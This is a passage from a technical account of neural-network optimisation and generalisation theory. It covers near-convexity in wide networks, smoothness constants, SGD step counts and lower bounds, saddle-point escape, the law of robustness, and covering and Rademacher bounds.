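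Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, attribute this shrinkage to the difference between two norms. The size of the gradient depends on the combined effect of all neurons on the output, $\sqrt{m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)^2}=1$, whereas the size of the second derivative depends on the largest single effect, $1/\sqrt m$. In a wider network, each neuron contributes less to the output, so its contribution changes less and is closer to linear.

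If the curvature is at least $-\kappa$ on a region, then for any two points on a line segment inside it

$$\hat R(w')\ge\hat R(w)+\langle\nabla\hat R(w),w'-w\rangle-\frac{\kappa}{2}\|w'-w\|^2.$$

At a stationary point $w$ the middle term is zero, so the loss there exceeds the loss at any other point $w'$ by at most $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|w'-w\|^2$. Suppose all errors are at most 1 at the start. Since $\|\nabla f\|\le1$, they are at most 2 in the ball of radius 1 around the start. Any two points in this ball are at most 2 apart, so with $\kappa=0.0154$ the loss at every stationary point in it is within 0.031 of the lowest loss in the ball.

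Whether the ball contains a good network is a separate question. Liu and colleagues point out that the weights must move at least as far as the initial error divided by the largest gradient norm, which here is a distance of 1 to remove an error of 1 on a single example. Fitting many examples can require moving much farther. At distance $r$ the errors may reach $1+r$, and the possible excess loss grows to $1.54\,r^2(1+r)/\sqrt m$. For $r=10$ and $m=10{,}000$ this is 17, which is too large to be useful, and bringing it back to 0.031 requires about three billion neurons. In such results, "overparameterised" means that the network is wide relative to the distance the weights move, whatever the number of samples or the size of the target.

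Near-convexity also depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues prove that deep networks with a linear output layer have second derivatives of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, within any fixed distance of a random start. With a narrow middle layer or a non-linear output, the second derivatives generally do not shrink with width. For example, if the final output is $\tanh(f)$ and the label is $-1$, then at $f=1$ the Hessian of the loss has a term $-0.95\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, and this negative curvature does not shrink with width.

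### What depth and input size do to the constants

Doubling the length of the inputs doubles $\nabla f$ and quadruples $\nabla^2f$. Standard normal inputs in 100 dimensions have a squared length of about 100, which raises $\beta$ from about 1 to about 100 and reduces the safe step size by the same factor. Theorems that fix $\|x\|=1$ do not show this dependence on input length.

Depth is more expensive. Take a network of $L$ layers whose activations have slope at most 1 and are zero at zero, and let $s_j$ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $j$ can stretch a vector. The signal reaching layer $l$ has length at most $\|x\|\,s_1\cdots s_{l-1}$, and a change in that layer's output grows by at most $s_{l+1}\cdots s_L$ on its way to the end. Multiplying the two gives

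$$\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\|\le\|x\|\prod_{j\ne l}s_j.$$

If each of ten layers can stretch its input by a factor of 2, a change in the input can grow 1,024-fold. The gradient with respect to one layer's weights can reach 512 for inputs of length 1, and $\beta$ can exceed 262,000 because it contains the squared gradient. A proof that uses only the norms has to allow for these worst cases, even though they are reached only if the direction that each layer stretches most lines up with that of the next.

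For smooth activations, *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) bounds the change in the gradient by the distance moved times a polynomial of degree $2L-2$ in the weight norms. In a linear network, the degree is $2L-2$ because $\nabla f$ is a product of $L-1$ matrices and $\beta$ contains its square. Curved activations add terms to $\nabla^2f$. Liu and colleagues' bound for deep networks includes the constant $L(L^2\Lambda^{2L}+L\Lambda^L+1)$, where $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of a layer. This constant is about a billion for $L=10$ and $\Lambda=2$, and the bound guarantees near-linearity only once $\sqrt m$ exceeds it.

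Recent results still contain such factors. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses step sizes proportional to $C^{-L}$ and widths proportional to $C^L$, where the constant $C$ depends on the activation.

### Small losses have small gradients

Smoothness has a useful consequence for losses that are never negative. Apply the upper bound from the definition of $\beta$ to a step of length $\|\nabla\ell(w)\|/\beta$ straight downhill. The loss at the end of the step is at least zero, so

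$$0\le\ell\Big(w-\frac1\beta\nabla\ell(w)\Big)\le\ell(w)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\|\nabla\ell(w)\|^2,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|\nabla\ell(w)\|^2\le2\beta\,\ell(w).$$

Theorists call this the self-bounding property. For the W-shaped loss $(1-w^2)^2$ from the opening section, with $\beta=44$ on $[-2,2]$, the squared gradient at $w=2$ is 576 and the bound is $2\times44\times9=792$. The step used in the proof ends at about 1.45, inside the interval. If it had ended outside, $\beta=44$ would not have been valid for the whole step and the argument would have failed.

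This property gives a tighter bound than the constant $G$ when the loss is low. In the tanh network with errors of at most 2, $G$ only limits the squared gradient to 4. If the average loss has fallen to 0.01, the self-bounding property limits the average squared gradient over the examples to about 0.02. The noise in SGD's steps therefore shrinks as the network fits its data and disappears in the limit of a perfect fit. If the network cannot fit every example, some losses stay positive and the noise need not vanish.

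### Keeping SGD where the constants hold

In a deep network, the constants hold only while the weights stay bounded, and the near-convexity of the two-layer network holds only near the initial weights. A proof that uses these properties must therefore show that SGD stays in the region where they hold. Assuming this from the outset would be circular, so the proof proceeds by induction. It uses only the constants at the current step, where the weights are already known to be in the region, to show that the next step also ends there.

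For full gradient descent on the tanh network there is an easier route, because tanh is bounded. The output cannot exceed $\sqrt m$, so with labels in $[-1,1]$ and $m=10{,}000$, $\beta\le1.78$ everywhere. If $\eta\le1/\beta$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\hat R\|^2$. The squared gradients along the path therefore sum to at most $2\hat R(w_0)/\eta$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

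$$\|w_t-w_0\|\le\sqrt{2\eta t\,\hat R(w_0)}.$$

With an initial loss of 0.5 and $\eta=0.28$, a thousand steps cover a distance of at most 17.

A step of SGD may raise the empirical loss, so this argument fails. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) expands the squared distance from the start instead:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w_0\|^2=\|w_t-w_0\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla\ell(w_t)\|^2+2\eta\langle w_0-w_t,\nabla\ell(w_t)\rangle.$$

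The self-bounding property limits the second term to $2\beta\eta^2\ell(w_t)$. By near-convexity, the third is at most $2\eta\,(\ell(w_0)-\ell(w_t))$ plus a correction of order $1/\sqrt m$. If $\eta\le1/\beta$, the $-2\eta\,\ell(w_t)$ in the third term's bound cancels the second term, so each step adds at most $2\eta\,\ell(w_0)$ plus the correction to the squared distance from the start. If every example's initial loss is at most $C_0$ and the width is at least a constant times $(\eta T)^3$, the corrections stay small and SGD remains within $2\sqrt{\eta TC_0}$ of its start for all $T$ steps.

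For the tanh network with $C_0=0.5$, the constant is 76 and the condition is $m\ge76(\eta T)^3$. With $\eta=0.28$, ten thousand neurons are enough for 18 steps, but a thousand steps require about 1.7 billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper calls its distance bound crude. It also shows that if $\eta^2T$ stays bounded and $T$ is at most proportional to $n$, the expected squared distance to a good reference network does not grow with $\eta T$ as that bound does.

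Other remedies change the algorithm or the network instead of adding neurons. The most direct is projection, which moves the weights to the nearest point of a chosen ball after each step, so the constants for that ball always apply. But SGD may then settle on the boundary, where the gradient need not be small, and one still has to prove that the ball contains a good network.

Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Each update shrinks the weights by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ before taking the usual step, so if the original gradient never exceeds $G$, the norm of the weights never exceeds the larger of its initial value and $G/\lambda$. *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets* (2023) uses the logistic loss, which works well here because its slope in the output is at most 1, so the tanh network has $G=1$ everywhere. Weight decay also adds $\lambda$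 to every curvature. In the squared-loss example, $\lambda=0.02$ exceeds the size of the lowest curvature, $-0.015$, and makes the loss convex on the region where errors are at most 2. However, it also moves the minimum towards smaller weights, where the fit may be worse.

Small steps are the least intrusive remedy, since the weights move a distance of at most $\eta TG$ in $T$ steps. They also limit what the network can learn, because the output of the tanh network changes by no more than the distance the weights move. Mu and Klabjan choose the step size according to the current weight norms and obtain a guarantee for full gradient descent from any starting point, at any width and depth. Under their conditions, the smallest squared gradient norm seen so far falls at the rate $T^{-1/L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With ten layers, reducing this bound tenfold takes ten billion times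 as many steps. A small gradient also does not imply a small loss.

Normalisation limits the growth with depth. If each of $L$ blocks outputs its input plus $1/L$ times a function with Lipschitz constant 1, the blocks together stretch distances by at most $(1+1/L)^L$, which stays below 2.72 at any depth. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) proves that, with suitable multipliers on the blocks, a residual network's second-derivative constant does not depend on depth. The result applies when changes to the weights are measured in a norm built up from the layers, so the step sizes have to follow that norm too, which plain SGD's do not.

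### What breaks for ReLU

ReLU has a kink at zero. For one neuron with input 1, label 1 and loss $\tfrac12(\max(w,0)-1)^2$, the gradient is 0 just below $w=0$ and $-1$ just above it. The gradient can change by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite $\beta$ exists. $G$ remains finite on a bounded region.

The formula for near-convexity misses the negative curvature of a ReLU network's loss. Away from the kinks, the second derivative of ReLU is zero, so $\nabla^2f$ vanishes for a two-layer network with fixed output weights, and the formula gives no negative curvature. But the one-neuron loss is flat for $w<0$ and then falls to zero at $w=1$, which no convex function does. All its negative curvature is at the kink, where the second derivative does not exist. Richards and Kuzborskij give this as the obstacle to extending their analysis to ReLU, since the analysis relies on the lowest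 curvature.

One option is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, such as softplus, $\tfrac1k\ln(1+e^{kz})$. For $k=100$ it differs from ReLU by at most 0.007, but its second derivative reaches $k/4=25$. Matching the near-convexity of the tanh network then takes about a thousand times as many neurons, and a closer approximation takes even more. Proofs for very wide ReLU networks instead use a weaker inequality called semi-smoothness, which holds because few neurons switch between active and inactive during training.

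### Smoothness in the inputs: the law of robustness

The constants so far describe what happens when the weights change and the data stay fixed. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, bounds how much the output changes when the input changes. It measures robustness to small disturbances of the input and does not determine which step sizes are safe. Sensitivity to the input is still related to sensitivity to the weights, because the first layer depends on its weights and its input only through their product. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses this link to connect input gradients with the weight gradients that SGD follows. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out.

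A lower bound comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They prove that a network with $P$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions must have an input Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{nd/P}$. The theorem assumes that:

- the labels lie in $[-1,1]$ and contain noise, with average conditional variance $\sigma^2>0$;
- the parameters have at most polynomial size, and the output is Lipschitz continuous in them;
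- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

Isoperimetry means that for some constant $c$, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $K$ satisfies

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cK^2}\Big).$$

Normal inputs with covariance $I/d$ and uniform inputs on the unit sphere have this property. The conclusion is that, with high probability, every network in the class whose empirical squared error is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ satisfies

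$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

up to constants and logarithms.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of $\pm1$. A function with a small Lipschitz constant $K$ stays close to its mean on most inputs, so it cannot be near $1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others. Its chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A class with $P$ bounded parameters behaves roughly like a finite set of $e^P$ functions, again up to logarithms. The whole class is therefore unlikely to contain a function that fits the labels unless $K^2$ is at least of order $nd/P$. The product of the layer norms enters this argument only through its logarithm, so the factor of 1,024 from ten layers contributes about 7, whereas a step count would include the full 1,024.

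For the small Inception network on CIFAR10 with random labels, $\sqrt{nd/P}=\sqrt{50{,}000\times2{,}352/1{,}649{,}402}\approx8.4$, and reducing this to 1 would take about 118 million parameters. Having more parameters than training examples ($P>n$) is therefore enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs $P$ of order $nd$.

These numbers indicate only a scale. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is divided by 512 and by the square root of a logarithmic factor. Even if the images satisfied isoperimetry with $c=1$, this lower bound would be less than 0.01 for the Inception network. Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Guessing an effective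 dimension between 15 and 150, they predict that robust networks need $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under small disturbances jumped to about 90% at $2\times10^5$ parameters and reached 95% at $3\times10^6$.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law of robustness. For two layers, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor. The result holds for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations and for normal or spherical inputs. The proof uses the kinks that make optimisation harder. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every kink, however large the original weights are.

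Peter replaces isoperimetry of the input distribution with a weaker condition that allows exponential tails, such as those of independent Laplace variables. The same bound holds as long as $P$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61n$. The Inception example exceeds this limit, so the extension does not give the full bound for it. When $P$ is far above this limit, Peter constructs inputs for which a weaker bound is the best possible. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) allows any bounded input distribution, but its bound is then only of order $\sqrt{n/P}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$.

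The law gives a necessary condition for robustness, so a network with $nd$ parameters may still not be robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which networks with random, untrained hidden layers stay sensitive to their inputs however many parameters they have. The law also applies only to networks that fit the labels more closely than the noise level, so it does not cover a network that stops training at that level.

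## Counting the steps SGD needs from smoothness alone

$\beta$-smoothness alone is enough to bound the number of steps SGD needs to reach a point with a small gradient. Let $F$ be the function that SGD minimises, which is the empirical loss if SGD draws its examples from a fixed training set and the population loss if every step uses a fresh example. Let $\Delta=F(w_0)-\inf F$ be the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. The goal is a weight vector $w$ with $\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\epsilon$, so in this section $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for the gradient, not the loss.

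### The descent lemma and the standard counts

Putting a full gradient step $w'=w-\eta\nabla F(w)$ into the upper bound from smoothness gives the descent lemma:

$$F(w')\le F(w)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(w)\|^2.$$

The guaranteed drop is largest at $\eta=1/\beta$, where it equals $\|\nabla F(w)\|^2/(2\beta)$. While the gradient norm exceeds $\epsilon$, every step lowers the loss by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and the total drop cannot exceed $\Delta$. Gradient descent therefore reaches a point with gradient norm at most $\epsilon$ within $2\beta\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps. With $\beta=\Delta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 200. He and Jiang (2026) point out in *Gradient Descent Achieves $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Convergence* that the lemma is exact for $F(w)=\beta w^2/2$, where any step size above $2/\beta$ raises the loss.

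The count covers the worst function with the given $\beta$ and $\Delta$, so it can be far too high for a particular one. For the W-shaped loss $(1-w^2)^2$, started at $w=2$ with $\beta=44$ and $\Delta=9$, the count is 79,200 steps to reach a gradient of 0.1, but gradient descent with $\eta=1/44$ takes only 16 steps.

For SGD, suppose the variance of the noisy gradient, its expected squared distance from $\nabla F(w_t)$, is at most $\sigma^2$. For $\eta\le1/\beta$, the same calculation gives

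$$\mathbb E[F(w_{t+1})]\le\mathbb E[F(w_t)]-\frac\eta2\,\mathbb E\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2+\frac{\beta\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The progress is proportional to $\eta$ and the damage from noise to $\eta^2$, so SGD needs smaller steps. Summing over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\beta\eta\sigma^2.$$

The step size $\eta=\epsilon^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$ makes the second term $\epsilon^2/2$, and running for $T=8\beta\sigma^2\Delta/\epsilon^4$ steps makes the first term $\epsilon^2/2$ too. With $\beta=\sigma=\Delta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, SGD takes 80,000 steps of size 0.005. The guarantee applies to the weights at a randomly chosen step, and the weights at the last step may be worse.

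In general, full gradient descent takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps with a step size of order $1/\beta$, and SGD takes order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps with a step size of order $\epsilon^2$. Xu and colleagues prove that SGD also comes close to a nearly stationary point in order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps when the loss is truncated and Lipschitz but not smooth.

### From steps to computing time

In a fully connected network, computing the gradient on one example takes a few arithmetic operations per weight. The running time is therefore proportional to $T\times B\times P$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $B$ the batch size and $P$ the number of parameters.

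This reverses the comparison between 200 full gradient steps and 80,000 SGD steps. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, the full gradient steps require ten million gradients of single examples, while the SGD steps require 80,000. For the three-hidden-layer network from the random-label experiment, which has 1.7 million parameters, $TBP$ is about $1.7\times10^{13}$ for full gradient descent and $1.4\times10^{11}$ for SGD. Full gradient descent takes less computation than SGD when $n<4\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$. With 50,000 images and $\sigma^2=1$, this requires a tolerance below about 0.009.

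Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ examples divides its variance by $B$. The number of steps falls by the same factor, so the total number of gradient evaluations stays the same, though parallel hardware can finish sooner. This works until the step size reaches its limit of $1/\beta$, at $B=2\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$. In the example, this happens at a batch size of 200, where SGD needs 400 steps. Larger batches can at most halve that number of steps.

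### Which assumptions improve the exponent

Lower bounds show how far a better algorithm could reduce these counts. Carmon and colleagues built functions whose coordinates form a chain. Each gradient reveals at most one new coordinate, and the gradient norm stays above $\epsilon$ until the algorithm reaches the end of the chain. If $\beta$ is the only smoothness constant, the chain can contain on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ coordinates, so no method that uses only function values and gradients can improve on gradient descent's exponent.

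Arjevani and colleagues added noise to this construction. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) explains that each noisy gradient reveals the next link only with probability of order $\epsilon^2$, so each link takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ attempts. The chain has order $\epsilon^{-2}$ links, which brings the total to order $\epsilon^{-4}$, so SGD's exponent is also optimal. The same paper studies noise whose variance has no common bound, where the probability falls to order $\epsilon^4$. The usual assumption of a fixed variance bound $\sigma^2$ therefore matters for networks whose weights can grow without limit.

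Stronger assumptions allow faster algorithms. The table gives the number of gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms. All rows assume a finite $\beta$.

| Further assumption | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\epsilon^{-2}$, optimal | $\epsilon^{-4}$, optimal |
| Lipschitz second derivative | $\epsilon^{-7/4}$, optimal | $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ |
| Lipschitz third derivative | $\epsilon^{-5/3}$, optimal | $\epsilon^{-10/3}$ |
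| Lipschitz derivatives up to order $p>3$ | $\epsilon^{-5/3}$, optimal | $\epsilon^{-(3+1/p)}$ |
| Mean-squared smoothness | does not apply | $\epsilon^{-3}$, optimal |

For exact gradients under higher-order smoothness, Carmon and colleagues proved lower bounds with exponents of 12/7 and 8/5, while the best algorithms had 7/4 and 5/3 respectively. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, closed this gap for deterministic algorithms by replacing each link of the chain with a block that the algorithm must cross one coordinate at a time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the construction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Randomized First-Order Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, then proved that randomised algorithms cannot improve the exponent 5/3 either, however many further derivatives are Lipschitz.

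These lower bounds are proved in very high dimensions, of order $\epsilon^{-47/3}$ in the randomised proof, so a faster method might exist for a network of fixed size. Zhou cites a method that takes order $P^{1/4}\epsilon^{-13/8}$ gradients in $P$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is fewer than $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/P^2$.

He and Jiang reach $\epsilon^{-7/4}$ with ordinary gradient descent by varying only the step size. The step sizes in one of their 30-step schedules add up to $199/\beta$, compared with $30/\beta$ for 30 standard steps. Some steps are far longer than $2/\beta$ and would raise the loss on their own, but the shorter steps around them limit the increase. The schedule is designed for constant curvature, and second-order smoothness ensures that the curvature changes little along the way. The improvement appears only when $\epsilon$ is small. With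 $\beta=\rho=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, their rule gives the standard step, and the 30-step schedule requires $\epsilon$ of about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The analysis also needs exact gradients.

For noisy gradients, He (2024), in *A stochastic first-order method with multi-extrapolated momentum for highly smooth unconstrained optimization*, uses higher-order smoothness to average the noise away. Momentum averages gradients from earlier steps, which reduces their variance but introduces an error, because SGD computed them at other weights. With one extrapolation the update is

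$$z_t=w_t+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}(w_t-w_{t-1}),\qquad m_t=(1-\gamma)m_{t-1}+\gamma\,g(z_t),$$

where $g(z_t)$ is a noisy gradient at $z_t$ and $0<\gamma<1$. If $F$ is quadratic and $m_{t-1}$ is the exact gradient at $w_{t-1}$, then $m_t$ equals the gradient at $w_t$ on average. Otherwise, the error depends only on how much the curvature changes. He uses $p-1$ extrapolations to cancel further terms, which gives the exponent $3+1/p$. *Complexity of normalized stochastic first-order methods with momentum under heavy-tailed noise* (2025) extends the approach to noise that may have infinite variance.

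Mean-squared smoothness is a condition on the gradients of individual examples:

$$\mathbb E_z\|\nabla\ell(w;z)-\nabla\ell(w';z)\|^2\le\beta^2\|w-w'\|^2.$$

The two-layer tanh network meets this condition because the bound on its $\beta$ holds for every example separately. But the algorithms that reach the $\epsilon^{-3}$ rate compute the gradient of the same example at two successive weight vectors and use the difference. Plain SGD does not do this, so a proof about plain SGD cannot use that rate.

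### Leaving saddle points

The gradient is also zero at local maxima and at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent never moves if it starts exactly at the top of the bump in the W-shaped loss, but it moves away if it starts slightly to one side. With a curvature of $-4$ and a step size of $1/44$, each step multiplies the distance from the top by about $1+4/44$, so a displacement of $10^{-6}$ grows to 0.1 in about 130 steps.

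Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, therefore aim for an $\epsilon$-second-order stationary point, which satisfies

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w))\ge-\sqrt{\rho\epsilon},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest curvature in any direction. For the W-shaped loss with $\rho=48$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the limit is $-2.2$, which rules out the top of the bump.

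Second-order smoothness guarantees that leaving a saddle lowers the loss by a definite amount. Suppose the curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $-\kappa$, with the sign of $v$ chosen so that the gradient does not point uphill. Then

$$F(w+sv)\le F(w)-\frac{\kappa s^2}{2}+\frac{\rho s^3}{6},$$

and at $s=2\kappa/\rho$ the loss has fallen by at least $2\kappa^3/(3\rho^2)$. Without a finite $\rho$, the curvature could turn positive arbitrarily close to the saddle and no drop would be certain. With $\kappa=\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$, the drop is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon^3/\rho}$, so at most order $\Delta\sqrt{\rho/\epsilon^3}$ escapes can occur. Each takes order $\beta/\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$ steps, up to logarithms, because the displacement grows by a factor of about $1+\kappa/\beta$ per step. The product is $\beta\Delta/\epsilon^2$, the same order as the count that ignores saddles.

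The algorithm does not need to know $v$, because a random perturbation in $P$ dimensions typically has about $1/\sqrt P$ of its length along $v$. This component grows exponentially, so making up for its small initial size takes a number of extra steps proportional to $\log P$. Jin and colleagues add such a perturbation when the gradient is small, run gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, and stop if the loss has not fallen enough. The main difficulty is that the curvature changes as gradient descent moves. They prove that the starting points from which it stays stuck form a thin band, which a random perturbation is unlikely to land in.

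Their step count is of order $\beta\Delta/\epsilon^2$ times $\log^4P$. They call this "almost dimension-free", which is a fair description of how it scales with $P$, but $\log^4P$ is about 42,000 for the small Inception network, which has 1.6 million weights.

That is still far better than the first polynomial bound. Ge and colleagues (2015) added noise to every step of SGD and proved that it reaches a second-order stationary point in a number of steps polynomial in $P/\epsilon$. According to Jin and colleagues, this bound grows at least as fast as $P^4$, which is $7\times10^{24}$ for the same network.

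Two papers from 2019 reduced SGD's dependence on the dimension. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, in the nonconvex optimisation paper that opened this account, obtained a bound of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, up to logarithms, if the gradient of each example is Lipschitz, and $P$ times as many otherwise. Fang, Lin and Zhang analysed a restarted version of SGD, whose rate He gives as order $\epsilon^{-7/2}$, with the dimension again entering only through logarithms. This is consistent with the lower bound of $\epsilon^{-4}$, which applies to a class of functions that includes those with abruptly changing curvature.

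### From a stationary point to a low loss

None of these results bounds the loss at the point SGD reaches. For example, the loss of the single ReLU neuron discussed earlier, $\tfrac12(\max(w,0)-1)^2$, is constant at 0.5 for $w<0$. Every such point is second-order stationary for every $\epsilon$, yet the minimum loss is 0.

The missing step is to prove that wherever the loss is still too high, some small update would lower it. On a convex loss, a move towards the best network $w^\star$ does so, and convexity gives

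$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\ge\frac{F(w)-F(w^\star)}{\|w-w^\star\|}.$$

If $w^\star$ is at most a distance of 10 away, a gradient below 0.01 guarantees an excess loss below 0.1.

In a non-convex problem the useful update may have to be random. Suppose that at a point $w$ there is a random vector $v$ of length at most 1 such that, for some $c>0$ and every small enough $s$,

$$\mathbb E[F(w+sv)]\le F(w)-cs^2.$$

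Second-order smoothness limits the error of the quadratic approximation to $\rho s^3/6$, so

$$cs^2\le-s\,\langle\nabla F(w),\mathbb E[v]\rangle-\frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[v^\top\nabla^2F(w)\,v\big]+\frac{\rho s^3}{6}.$$

If $s\le3c/\rho$, the last term is at most half the left-hand side. The first two terms must then add up to at least the other half, so either the gradient norm is at least $cs/4$ or some direction has curvature of $-c/2$ or lower. If the update works at $s=3c/\rho$, then $w$ cannot be an $\epsilon$-second-order stationary point for any $\epsilon<c^2/(4\rho)$. If this holds at every point with high loss, any algorithm that finds such a stationary point has found a point with low loss. If the update averages to zero, the gradient term vanishes and only the negative-curvature case is possible.

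At the top of the bump in the middle of the W-shaped loss curve, the gradient is zero, but a random update can still lower the loss. Moving $w$ from 0 to $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability has no effect on average to first order, but both moves raise the network's output to $s^2$ and lower the loss from 1 to $1-2s^2+s^4$.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues use a matrix version of this update for three-layer networks. Let $W^\star$ and $V^\star$ be changes to the two hidden layers whose product, passed through the network, approximates the target. The update is $\sqrt\eta\,\Sigma W^\star$ in the first layer and $\sqrt\eta\,V^\star\Sigma$ in the second, where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of random signs. Terms with a single $\Sigma$ average to zero. The signs cancel in the product of the two changes, so a contribution of size $\eta$ moves the output towards the target for every draw of $\Sigma$. The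 proof only requires that this update exists, and SGD never computes it because it depends on the unknown target.

Whenever the regularised loss is clearly above $(1+\gamma)\mathrm{OPT}$, the level in the three-layer theorem, either this update or a little weight decay multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\gamma/4$. This loss includes the penalty on large weights, so keeping it bounded also keeps the weights in the region where the update exists.

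The ReLU kinks would make $\rho$ infinite, so the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the weights and uses the loss averaged over that noise. Averaging a ReLU over noise of standard deviation $\tau$ in its input gives a smooth function with second derivative at most $0.4/\tau$. The theorem of Ge and colleagues then gives a number of steps polynomial in the width, though Allen-Zhu and colleagues don't state the exponent.

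## Bounding the gap by the size of the set of reachable networks

After proving that SGD reaches a low empirical loss, we must still bound the generalisation gap at the weights it reaches. One way, sketched in the opening section, is to bound the gap for every network that training could return. Theorists call this uniform convergence.

### The covering argument

For a finite set of $N$ networks with losses in $[0,b]$, Hoeffding's inequality is nearly enough. If each network may break its guarantee with probability at most $\delta/N$, the failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $N$ networks then satisfy

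$$|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Real weights vary continuously, so the proof replaces the infinite set of networks with a grid. Suppose each of the $P$ weights lies in $[-r,r]$ and the loss is Lipschitz continuous in the weights with constant $G$. Cut each interval into pieces of length $h$ and put a grid point at the centre of every cell. This takes $(2r/h)^P$ points, and every network lies within $h\sqrt P/2$ of one of them. Moving from a network to its nearest grid point changes $R$ and $\hat R$ by at most $Gh\sqrt P/2$ each, so every network in the box satisfies

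$$|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le b\sqrt{\frac{P\ln(2r/h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+Gh\sqrt P.$$

Choosing $h=b/(G\sqrt{Pn})$ reduces the last term to $b/\sqrt n$. The whole bound is then of order $b\sqrt{P\log(\cdot)/n}$, where the logarithm contains $rG\sqrt{Pn}/b$. If the loss has no natural upper limit, truncating it provides $b$.

Since $G$ appears only inside the logarithm, a crude estimate of it is enough, as in the proof of the law of robustness. If the logarithm is 10, overestimating $G$ by a factor of 1,024 raises the bound by only 30%.

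The number of parameters $P$, however, is outside the logarithm in the bound $b\sqrt{P\log(\cdot)/n}$. With $P=1{,}000{,}000$, $n=100{,}000$ and a logarithm of 10, the bound is $10b$, although the gap can never exceed $b$. Reducing the bound to $0.1b$ would take a billion examples. The covering argument is enough for a theorem that guarantees only a polynomial number of samples, because such a theorem can require $n$ to be much larger than $P$. For the 50-neuron student network of the opening section, which has 5,050 parameters, the same formula gives $0.7b$ at 100,000 samples and $0.07b$ at ten million.

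### Rademacher complexity

Counting grid points treats two networks as different even if they compute almost the same function. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the functions in a class $\mathcal F$ can match random signs on the actual inputs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is independently $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ outputs on the sample has complexity 1. Networks that can fit random labels come close to this, so the class still has to be restricted in some way.

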